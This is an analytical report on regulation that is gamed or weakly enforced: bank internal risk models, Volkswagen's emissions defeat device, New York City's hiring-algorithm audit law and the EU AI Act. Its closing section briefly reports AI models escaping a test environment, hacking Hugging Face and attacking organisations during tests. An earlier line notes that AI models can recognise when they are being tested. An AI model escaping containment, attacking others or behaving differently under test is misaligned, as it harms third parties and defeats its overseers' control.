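| Above 1.1% | 1.2 times | 13.5 | 14.3 |

By a rough calculation, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion (76%) more capital for the unsecured part of these loans if they had used actual default rates. The banks' estimates of default rates were too low in every year, including during the recovery, and not just in the recession, when models based on past data tend to look too optimistic.

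The interest rates suggest the banks knew that the loans under the new approach were not safer, as they had reported them to be. They charged an average of 8.8% on these loans and 7.9% on the others. The difference remained when Behn and colleagues compared loans to the same company. This evidence is weaker than the rest because the register did not record interest rates, so Behn and colleagues had to calculate them from company accounts for a small part of the sample. They also acknowledged in a 2015 draft that a bank can charge more because the borrower cannot borrow elsewhere.

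### Could the banks have made an honest mistake?

The first portfolios to switch were unusual because banks started with those for which they had the most data. This should have made the estimates better. The models for these portfolios were better at telling risky borrowers from safe ones, but they still underestimated the overall level of risk.

The winner's curse is a more serious alternative. If five banks assess a company honestly, some will be too optimistic by chance. The most optimistic bank needs the least capital for the loan, so it can offer the best terms and win the business, and only its estimate goes into the register. The registered estimates would then be too low even if no bank had deliberately lowered its figures. Behn and colleagues accept that this may have happened, but think the interest rates show that banks were partly aware their estimates were too low. They also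 found that banks with less spare capital reported lower default probabilities for the same company in the same year. Those banks had the most to gain from low estimates, so the pattern is hard to explain as honest error.

The problem was concentrated in new loans. Banks' estimates had a larger error for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made the year before, by about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. The study did not find that banks lowered their estimates for existing customers when a portfolio switched, which supervisors would probably have noticed. Loan officers can use some judgement about a new borrower, such as how good its managers are, and may have stopped recording bad impressions that would raise the bank's capital requirement.

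The supervisors were closely involved and still missed the understated risk, partly because defaults are rare. For the safest group, the reported default probability averaged 0.06% and the true one 0.53%. Even at the true rate, a portfolio of 200 loans would have no defaults in about one year in three. Supervisors were also checking hundreds of models one at a time, whereas Behn and colleagues examined them together, several years later. Nor did supervisors see the interest rates on individual loans.

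The reform did have one effect its designers wanted. Banks with their own models increased lending by about 9% relative to other banks, especially to borrowers they rated as safe. Whether that was worth the weaker protection depends on how much the extra loans helped the economy, which the study did not measure. Only the largest banks could afford the models, so the reform also helped them take business from smaller ones.

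### Would a simpler rule work better?

In *The dog and the frisbee*, Haldane and Madouros (2012) of the Bank of England argued that bank rules had become too complicated to work. The Basel rulebook had grown from 30 pages to 347 in its second version and 616 in its third, and a large bank's calculations could involve millions of estimated numbers. Banks typically had 20 to 30 years of data for estimating credit risk, which is barely one cycle of boom and crisis. A complicated model can fit such a short history closely and still predict badly, because it fits the accidents of the period as well as the lasting patterns.

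They tested this on about 100 of the world's largest banks, 37 of which failed or needed government help in the financial crisis. Before the crisis, the risk-weighted capital ratios of the banks that failed were not significantly different from those of the survivors. But their leverage ratios, which divide capital by total assets without risk weights, were significantly lower, by 1.2 percentage points on average.

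The result was reversed for some 8,500 mostly small American banks, where the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure and the leverage ratio was not statistically significant. Haldane and Madouros gave two possible reasons. Small banks have simpler loans, whose risk is easier to estimate. American banks were also already subject to a minimum leverage ratio, which may have encouraged them to choose riskier assets.

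If the second reason is right, it considerably weakens the case for the simple rule. The leverage ratio predicted failure well among large international banks, but few countries outside North America had made it a requirement, so most of those banks had little to gain from gaming it. A 4% leverage limit requires 4 of capital for every 100 of assets, whether those assets are government bonds or risky property loans. Because the property loans pay more, the limit gives banks a reason to choose them, as Basel I did with its riskier assets. Haldane and Madouros recognised the problem and suggested giving the two ratios equal standing, since a bank that games one will often do worse on the other.

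The evidence from large banks is also rather limited, because it comes from preliminary research that covers a single crisis and counts government rescues as failures, although governments choose whom to rescue. The Building Societies Association, which represents customer-owned British mortgage lenders, raised a more practical objection. In its response to a British review, *Leverage Ratio Review Interim Report*, it argued that the leverage ratio should be a cross-check on risk-weighted capital and not a parallel requirement. Its members had an obvious interest, because they mostly make low-risk mortgages and a rule that ignores risk costs them the most.

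In their second experiment, which did not involve gaming, Haldane and Madouros built a model of American bank failures from five standard indicators and estimated it on a random sample of 100 banks. The model predicted failures among other banks less well than giving every bank the average chance of failure. The model improved when estimated on 1,000 banks, but a single measure of liquidity still predicted failures better. A regulator that relies on banks' models therefore has to worry about honest error as well as banks' incentives to game them.

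### The output floor

Basel III let banks keep using their own models but limited how far the models could lower their capital requirements. It added a minimum leverage ratio of 3%, although Haldane and Madouros estimated that the largest banks would have needed more than 7% to guard against failure in the crisis. A later revision added an output floor. According to *Basel III output floor set to bind 24% of banks*, the floor prevents a bank's models from reducing its requirement below 72.5% of what the standard approach would give.

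Suppose the standard approach gives a bank's loans an average risk weight of 80%, while its own models give 35%. For each 100 of loans, the bank would need capital of 6.4 under the standard approach and 2.8 under its own models. The floor is 72.5% of the standard requirement, so the bank must now hold at least 4.64. Once it reaches the floor, a more optimistic estimate doesn't reduce its requirement any further. But the standard weights then determine its capital, so it again has some reason to look for the riskiest loans in each category.

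The floor was due to start in 2022 but came later almost everywhere, as JD Supra's *Prudential regulation in 2026* recounts. By October 2025 most members of the Basel Committee had adopted it, according to Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel 3* (2026). These are the positions of the largest Western jurisdictions in 2026:

| | Start | Status of the floor |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | January 2025 | Phasing in, fully applied in 2032 |
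| United Kingdom | January 2027 | Final rules published in January 2026, phasing in until 2030 |
| United States | Proposal of March 2026 | No general 72.5% floor |

The American plan is only partly a retreat. According to CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, it would remove most internal models for credit risk and keep them mainly for trading, which would leave less for a floor to limit. Haldane and Madouros had also called for removing models. But a simple rule can still set the capital requirement too low, and the plan is part of a broader relaxation of bank rules. Bloomberg Law's *US Twist on Bank Trading Rules Fuels Parity Demands in EU* (2026) reports that the plan has led to calls for similar treatment in Europe.

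CEPS opposes weakening the European floor and says there is no evidence that capital requirements have limited lending by euro-area banks. That claim is too strong, because the German banks lent more when their requirements fell. The better argument for the floor is that it limits the damage from models that supervisors can't reliably check. Nobody can yet say whether the floor has made banks safer, because it is not fully in force in Europe and has not been tested in a crisis.

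### The diesel test

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, or NOx, which damage the lungs and help form smog. Before selling a new model, a carmaker must show that its exhaust is within legal limits, a process called type approval in Europe. A technician places the car on rollers, which work like a treadmill, and drives it through a fixed sequence of speeds while instruments analyse the exhaust. Every car gets the same test, so the results are comparable. But the carmaker knows exactly what the test involves, and until 2017 Europe required no other proof of compliance (ICCT, 2016).

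In 2012, the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, knew that diesel cars in Europe emitted far more NOx on the road than in the laboratory. American limits were stricter. According to Thiruvengadam (2019), an engineer on the project, ICCT wanted to test diesels sold in the United States to show European legislators that low emissions were feasible. It hired a team at West Virginia University for about $69,000 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

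The engineers fitted three diesel cars, two of them Volkswagens, with portable instruments that measured the exhaust on the road. They drove the cars on several routes in California and took one nearly 4,000 km, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. California's air regulator also tested two of the cars on rollers in its laboratory.

*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, May 2014) reported the results. Both Volkswagens passed in the laboratory, but on the road one emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road as well, so the technology could meet it.

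A car can pollute more on the road than in the laboratory without any cheating. Climbing a hill with the air conditioning on, for example, produces more emissions than running on laboratory rollers. Daniel Carder, one of the engineers, said in WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017) that a difference of three to four times would not have surprised him. The Volkswagen figures were well above that, but the engineers did not know why and did not accuse the company.

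The explanation was in the engine software. It detected tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. During a test, it ran the emissions controls fully. Otherwise it turned them down, which reduced wear on the equipment and saved the owner some fuel or exhaust fluid.

For more than a year after the report, Volkswagen blamed technical problems. It offered a recall in December 2014, but California's regulator tested repaired cars and found that they still polluted too much. California and the EPA then made clear that they would not approve the 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation, and on 3 September 2015 Volkswagen's engineers admitted what they had done. The university's measurements had exposed the problem, but Volkswagen confessed because regulators could refuse approval. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

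### Other carmakers and the road test

Other manufacturers' diesels, like Volkswagen's, were much dirtier on the road than in tests. Recent European diesel cars averaged 5 to 7 times the limit, according to ICCT's press release on the new European test. In 2018, roadside measurements showed four groups of manufacturers averaging more than 12 times the limit, according to GreenFleet's *All Euro 6 diesels exceed NOx limits in real world driving*. Some of these companies had used gaps in the rules. For example, many cars reduced their emissions controls in cool weather. The makers said this protected the engine, a justification European law allowed in some circumstances, but European judges have since read that exception narrowly.

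CCAC's *New study quantifies global health environmental impacts* attributes about 11,400 early deaths in the European Union in 2015 to diesel emissions above the legal limits. Cars and other light vehicles accounted for about six in ten of those deaths. These estimates come from models of air pollution and disease, so the exact number is uncertain. Volkswagen's software can explain only part of the total, since other makers' cars polluted as much or more.

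European regulators had repeatedly tightened the NOx limits, yet for a long time each new generation of diesel cars emitted more on the road than the last. The change that finally worked was requiring new models, from September 2017, to also pass a test on public roads with portable instruments on board. The European Commission had been studying road tests since 2007, so the change was not a response to the scandal alone. At first a car could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road. According to ICCT, the allowance was due to fall to 1.5 times from September 2019.

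TU Dresden (2025) used roadside instruments to measure emissions from passing cars across Europe between 2013 and 2023, and concluded that the road test had finally brought diesel NOx into line with the requirements. This is a before-and-after comparison, so some of the improvement may be due to the scandal, which must have frightened carmakers too. Trucks provide a second comparison. Their approval rules had already included road measurements for several years when CleanTechnica's *Euro 6 Diesel Cars Emit NOx At Double Rate Of Modern Trucks* (2017) reported that modern trucks and buses emitted about half as much NOx as new diesel cars, so carmakers evidently could have done better earlier.

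A company can also design cars to pass a road test. Transport & Environment (2018), a campaign group, complained that some cars passed the new test but still polluted too much when customers drove them, and the ICCT warned that the test left out some ordinary driving situations. Researchers at TU Dresden recommend continuing to monitor cars in use. Roadside instruments are well suited to this because they measure emissions from whichever cars drive past.

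The older cars are harder to deal with. Repairs to the affected Volkswagens in Britain reduced their NOx emissions by only about a third, and many diesels from before 2017 are still on the road.

### Optimism and deception

The German banks and Volkswagen had similar incentives. In each case the regulator relied on a measure that the firm could predict and meet cheaply, and rarely saw the real outcome. But the banks' figures could be too low without anyone lying. A manager choosing between two defensible models may pick the one that needs less capital, and hundreds of such choices add up. Behn and colleagues state that their study is not about outright fraud. Volkswagen's engineers, by contrast, wrote software to make the car behave differently during a test, and the company then misled the regulators who asked about it.

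This difference matters most for punishment. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017, and the affair has cost it more than €30 billion, which should discourage other companies from writing similar software. Prosecutors can do little about a bank's optimism, because the bank can always say it did its best with the data it had, and usually nobody can prove otherwise.

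If a company is merely optimistic about its product, repeating the official test or using a larger sample will eventually reveal the error. Repeating the laboratory test would not have exposed Volkswagen's deception, because the cars would have passed every time. To catch this kind of deception, regulators need a test that the product can't distinguish from ordinary use. Such a test is also difficult to design for AI models that can recognise when someone is testing them.

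The road test worked against both problems because an instrument can measure a car's NOx emissions directly, within minutes. Nobody can measure the risk of a loan that way, and a supervisor who waits for defaults may have to wait for the next recession. Bank regulators have therefore mostly used the floor and the leverage ratio to limit how much banks gain from optimistic risk estimates, instead of trying to detect them.

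Supervisors could probably detect more underestimation of loan risk than they do. In 2009 the British regulator asked banks how much capital they would hold against the same imaginary set of loans, which makes an unusually optimistic bank stand out. A central bank with a loan register could make that comparison every year with real borrowers, as Behn and colleagues did, although the comparison would not help if all the banks were too optimistic. Supervisors could also collect the interest rates banks charge on their loans, which predicted defaults better than the banks' official estimates. If those rates began to affect a bank's capital, the bank might charge less interest and add a fee, so supervisors would need to collect the fees as well.

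## New York City's law on hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use software to sift job applicants to have an outside auditor test it for bias, and to publish the results. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023, and it was the first anywhere to require such audits of commercial software. The city has no list of the employers that use this software, so it relies on them to come forward. Bank supervisors, by contrast, know which banks use their own risk models because they must approve every model. Because the audit results are public, researchers have been able to study compliance with the law, which they can rarely do with rules written for AI.

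### What employers must do

The law covers "automated employment decision tools", such as programs that score résumés or rank staff for promotion. An employer that uses one must

- have an audit less than a year old from an independent auditor, who may not have helped to develop the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor
- publish a summary of the results on the jobs section of its website
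- notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

The notice must explain how to ask for a different selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, with fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

Local Law 144 does not forbid biased tools. An employer can publish an audit showing severe bias and keep using the software, as long as it does not break other discrimination laws. The law was meant to push employers towards fairer tools through publicity, the fear of lawsuits and applicants' own choices.

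### Which tools count

The 2021 law applies to software that employers use "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". That could cover almost any score a recruiter looks at. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limited the phrase to cases where the employer relies solely on the software's output, gives it more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones.

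The department reached this wording after two drafts and two public hearings. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found industry lobbying had shaped the definition. Not all the changes favoured employers, since the final version widened the range of techniques that count as machine learning or AI. But the wider range matters little if an employer can escape the law by changing how much weight it gives the tool's result.

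Suppose two employers buy the same résumé-scoring program and give its score 40% of the weight in their hiring decisions. The first splits the other 60% equally between an interview and a work sample. The score counts for more than either, so the law applies and the employer needs an audit. The second gives the other 60% to an interview alone, so the law does not apply unless the employer uses the score to overrule the interview.

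Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. They do not have to report that decision to anyone, and applicants have no formal way to challenge it.

### What the impact ratio can and cannot show

The main result of an audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and the software passes 60 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 30% and 20%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Auditors calculate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women.

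A ratio of 0.67 does not show why women passed at a lower rate than men. The software may be biased, or the men who applied may have had more relevant experience. The ratio also does not show whether human recruiters would have been fairer, because the law does not require employers to audit recruiters' decisions. The audit does not have to cover age or disability either.

In small groups, selecting one more person can change the ratio substantially. The department's example includes 17 Native American women, of whom the tool selected seven, for a ratio of 0.79. If it had selected eight, the ratio would have been 0.90. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, though they must still report the group's number of applicants and selection rate. This avoids some meaningless ratios, but it means the audits often give no ratio for Native Americans and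 Pacific Islanders.

If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. An employer that interviews only the top 10% of scorers could therefore have a perfect ratio even if nearly everyone it interviews is a man.

Employers may also pool their data. Suppose ten employers use the same tool, and each has 100 male and 100 female applicants. The tool selects 30 men and 30 women at nine of them, and 30 men and 10 women at the tenth. The tenth employer's own ratio is 0.33, but all ten can publish the pooled ratio of 0.93.

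Many applicants do not state their sex or race, and auditors leave them out of the calculation. If another 100 people of unknown sex had applied in the first example, and all were women, the true selection rate for women could be anywhere from 40 in 300 to 140 in 300. With the men's rate unchanged, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.44 to 1.56. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits that gave the number of missing applicants, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group, and when they assumed that these applicants resembled the others, the figure fell to 28%.

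### A search of 391 employers

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how many employers were following the law. They started with a list of employers that had recently hired Cornell University graduates, added leading internship providers and some employers whose audits they had already found, and drew a random sample of 391. In October and November 2023, 155 trained students spent up to 30 minutes searching each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages for audits and notices, as a job seeker might. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

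| | Employers | Audits found | Notices found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Not advertising jobs there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. The students often clicked through 17 or more pages and found nothing, and some of the documents were in website footers or among unrelated legal notices. The 5% figure may be too high for employers in general, because the list included some that the researchers already knew had published audits.

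The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. An employer with no published audit might not use such software, or may have correctly decided that the law does not cover it. It may also have never heard of the law, be waiting for an auditor, or be hiding a bad result. Nobody outside the company can tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied. Of these, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and two supplied audits that the search had missed.

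Some employers appear to have hidden bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that level. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. A low ratio could help rejected applicants or the federal employment regulator bring a discrimination case, which could cost an employer far more than the maximum fine for one continuing violation ($1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year).

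### The quality of the published audits

Gerchick and colleagues, two of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This conflicts less than it seems to with the earlier study, in which 2.3% of ratios were low, because one audit can contain more than 20 ratios. If the same share were low here and the low ratios were scattered at random, about 40% of audits with 23 ratios would have at least one low ratio.

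Many of the audits were poor. The rules let auditors use artificial test data when there is too little real data, and 16% of the reports did. Some auditors generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, so any difference between groups was due to chance. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible under the official formula. The law also requires employers to state when they first used the tool, but 86% of the audits omitted that date.

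### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reported on the law's first two years and called the city's enforcement "ineffective". The department mostly waited for complaints and received very few. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* (2026), a blog post from an IT company, reports two complaints in two years and 12 test calls by the state auditors to the city's 311 helpline. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the test calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

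The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the independence of a company's auditor, the data and where the results appeared. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook for these reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

Researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled lists of employers with published audits, and the 32 companies came from those lists. The department was therefore checking employers that had at least tried to comply, and could not have found one that used a covered tool and published nothing.

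Timko and Schmidt describe the city's reply in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells the audits that the law requires, so it would gain from stricter enforcement. The department said it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread violations, but the second claim is unconvincing because it had hardly looked. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to handle complaints properly and review audits more thoroughly. It declined to study why so few people complain, set up a way to find violations without complaints, or fully investigate the potential violations that the state auditors had found.

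Enforcement may have become tougher in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November law firm alert, describes a more aggressive department with more money and staff under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission. That description covers all of the department's work, of which hiring software is a small part. In City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), the city council also ordered a study of how such tools affect employees.

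### Why so few audits appeared

The law's narrow definition is probably a large part of why so few employers posted audits. Nearly all the employers that replied to Wright and colleagues said they were not covered, and many of them may have been right. Wright and colleagues suggest covering any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. This would cover some harmless software, but employers could no longer avoid an audit by describing their decisions differently.

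Relying on complaints made the problem worse. Workers notice when an employer doesn't pay them, but rejected applicants usually can't tell whether a program scored them, let alone how much the score counted, and a better helpline will not change that. The city could instead require large employers to declare each year whether they use software to score applicants, and then check a sample of the declarations. Failing to declare would then be illegal, and inspectors could catch employers that lied.

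The lack of an established auditing profession explains the poor quality of the audits better than their small number. Employers could find auditors, since Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 auditing organisations, and some employers did not publish the audits they had paid for. An accountant who checks a company's books follows detailed standards. As Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, New York's rules leave it largely to the auditor or a standards body to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The vendor usually holds the data, while the employer has the legal duty to get an audit. Auditors of frontier AI developers would also need to settle questions of access, evidence and interpretation.

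### The case for going first

Defenders of the law can reasonably argue that somebody had to go first. Before 2023 there was little demand for bias audits and almost no public data from them. Several firms now conduct them, and researchers have a reusable dataset of results. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) offer lessons from the law to other cities and states in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, though they work for an auditing firm and would benefit if more places required audits. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to help by making employers measure what their tools do and consider whether they need them. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York.

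This argument is a good reason to have tried the law, but it does little to justify keeping it unchanged. Nobody knows whether the law has reduced discrimination, and the employer that gave up its software may have gone back to recruiters who are more biased than the software. Most of the useful lessons are about defects in the law, such as the lack of a central collection of audits, and the city could fix these without waiting for another state to legislate.

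Later laws have so far copied New York's notice requirement more often than its audit requirement. According to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), a Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 draws on New York's but requires employers only to tell people about the tools. It also lets evidence of anti-bias testing count in discrimination cases, which gives employers some reason to pay for an audit voluntarily. Illinois also requires notice, and since January 2026 it has banned employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, a ban that New York's law does not include.

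## The European Union's AI Act

Unlike New York's law, which covers one use of AI, the European Union's AI Act covers many, from hiring software to border control, in all 27 member states. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021 and sorted AI systems by use. The proposal would ban a few uses, put strict requirements on "high-risk" ones, and make chatbots and similar products tell people they were dealing with a machine. It would add no requirements for spam filters and most other software.

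OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen months later. The model behind it could write a poem, a contract or a diagnosis, so it did not clearly fit into a law that sorted products by their use. The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, added a chapter on general-purpose models. That chapter sorts models by capability instead, according to a timeline, last updated in October 2026, in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

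The law entered into force in August 2024, but most of its duties were to start later. In 2026 the EU amended it through a second law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the start of the high-risk rules to December 2027. As a result, the chapter on general-purpose models, which was added late, became enforceable before the high-risk rules at the core of the original proposal. The Commission has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

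### Ten doublings

METR, a research group that tests AI models, offers one measure of how far the technology moved in the meantime. It gives the same tasks to models and skilled people. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every 196 days since 2019.

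The Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021 and gained its powers over models, including the power to fine their developers, 1,929 days later, on 2 August 2026. If the length of the tasks that the best model can manage doubles every 196 days, it would double about 9.8 times in that period. A starting length of one minute at the time of the proposal would therefore grow to about 15 hours.

| Date | Event | Days since the proposal | Doublings, at 196 days each |
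|---|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | 0 | 0 |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 588 | 3 |
| 1 August 2024 | Act enters into force | 1,198 | 6 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | 1,564 | 8 |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties | 1,929 | 10 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules begin for listed uses, such as hiring | 2,416 | 12 |
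| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules begin for AI in regulated products | 2,660 | 14 |

The last two rows assume that the trend continues, which it may not. The recent rows are also uncertain, because METR says that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the best models have reached that limit. A single average also obscures changes in the doubling time. In the same January table, the doubling time since 2024 was only 89 days, though METR has since corrected some recent values downwards. At that rate, the two years between the Act's entry into force and the start of enforcement would contain about eight doublings instead of four.

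METR's tasks are also mostly software work, so results on them are weak evidence about the medical devices and exam-marking programs that the high-risk rules cover. Nor do rules become outdated at the same rate as models' horizons grow. The duty to tell people they are talking to a machine, for example, makes as much sense for a model of 2026 as for one of 2021. Ten doublings is a fair measure of how much the technology changed while Europe prepared to regulate it, but it doesn't measure how much of the law went out of date.

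The Act wasn't slow by legislative standards. It took 3.3 years from proposal to entry into force, close to the average that Public Citizen calculated for major American rules. Legislators added the other two years before enforcement to give companies and regulators time to prepare.

### How the drafters tried to allow for change

The Act's authors knew that AI would change, and they left several parts of the law open to adjustment.

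The risk categories are based on how a system is used, so a new kind of algorithm doesn't take a product outside the law. According to National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines*, a system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, such as some medical devices, or because it serves a purpose in one of eight listed areas, which include employment, education, policing and migration. The Commission can add uses to the list without a new law.

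A company can exempt a product in a listed area if it believes the product is harmless, such as a tool that only converts job applications to a standard format. It must write down its assessment, which national authorities can request, and enter the product in an EU database. Employers in New York make a similar decision without telling anyone. The Omnibus shortened the database entry but kept the requirement, so European inspectors will at least have a list of exempted products to check.

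For general-purpose models, the drafters needed a sign of capability that a developer could know early. They chose the amount of computation used in training. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Its developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. A common approximation is

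Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of words in its training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold of 10^25. With 400 billion parameters, it would take 3.6 × 10^25, well above the threshold. Ten thousand of the AI chips that developers were buying in 2024 could perform 10^25 operations in about a month.

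A developer can calculate this number before training begins, and it does not depend on how the model behaves in a test. But computation is only a proxy for danger. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computation, so more capable models gradually fall below a fixed threshold. They can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, or let a model compute for longer when it answers a question. Cheaper chips also allow more companies to exceed the threshold, some with models that are no longer remarkable.

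The Act therefore lets the Commission change the threshold, or designate a model below it on other grounds, such as how many businesses use it. A developer above the threshold can also argue that its model is not dangerous. None of the 47 recitals that explain the 2026 amendments concerns the threshold. The threshold still serves its main purpose of identifying the leading models, because those of 2026 almost certainly exceed it by a wide margin. It is less useful for deciding which of the many models near it deserve attention.

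The law states the duties for these models in general terms, and a code of practice fills in the details. The code is voluntary, but a developer that rejects it must show compliance another way. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

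The code has worked better than the technical standards meant to do the same job for high-risk systems. It was ready in time for the model duties of August 2025, and regulators can revise it without going back to Parliament. But it is legally weaker. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), describes such codes as having "limited legal effect", because a company that follows one is not presumed to have obeyed the law.

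### Why the standards were late

Only a harmonised standard provides that presumption. It is a technical document that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. For example, the Act requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. A standard should explain how to measure accuracy and what records to keep, so that a company does not have to guess what an inspector will accept.

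In May 2023 the Commission asked the two main standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to produce AI standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. The first standard, on how companies should organise quality management, appeared in October 2026, according to European Parliament Research. The others were still unfinished, and the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models.

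Some of the delay was predictable. The Commission made its request more than a year before the final text of the law appeared, so the committees began work on rules that politicians were still rewriting. The committees also need agreement among experts from many countries, which takes time. The subject was harder than their usual work, too. Engineers know how to test a lift cable, but there is no accepted test for whether a program that marks exams treats pupils fairly enough, and simple measures such as New York's impact ratio can mislead.

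Industry usually has a strong presence in standards work, which outsiders find hard to follow. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to ensure more openness in the development of AI standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). This could make the process fairer but probably wouldn't speed it up.

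The standards bodies were late, and several governments were also slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules. The Commission missed a deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk because, one of its officials said, it needed more time to provide legal certainty. It could also write its own "common specifications" if standards were late, but those were not ready either.

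### Questions for the developers

The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself and order changes. In serious cases, the Commission can restrict a model or remove it from the European market. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher. For a company with annual sales of €30 billion, the maximum would be €900 million, far more than the $3.1 million the FAA proposed to fine Boeing.

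The AI Office first used its powers in late August 2026, when it sent developers formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. In the first, the office asked developers, including some of the most advanced, how they secure their models, whether outside experts test them and how the developers monitor them after release. It sent the second to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data and had not joined informal talks with it.

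Lawyers' accounts of the requests differ. Mondaq dates them to 29 August and calls them legally binding. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August and says they were titled "Simple request for information". A company may leave a "simple" request unanswered under the rules for AI systems, but the separate rules for models let the Commission fine a developer that ignores a request. The recipients therefore had good reason to treat these requests as binding.

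The second set is more impressive than it sounds because the AI Office looked for companies that had published nothing and wrote to them. New York's department reviewed only employers that had already published audits. Some of the 30 may not have broken the law, since models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Two incidents from the summer are a harder test. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had attacked three organisations during tests. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said it was high time for developers to "get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall a model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, points out that the Commission had never before publicly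 mentioned a recall in response to specific incidents.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports her saying that the companies had filed incident reports as the law requires, but that these did not give the Commission an overall picture. It had learned of some incidents from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

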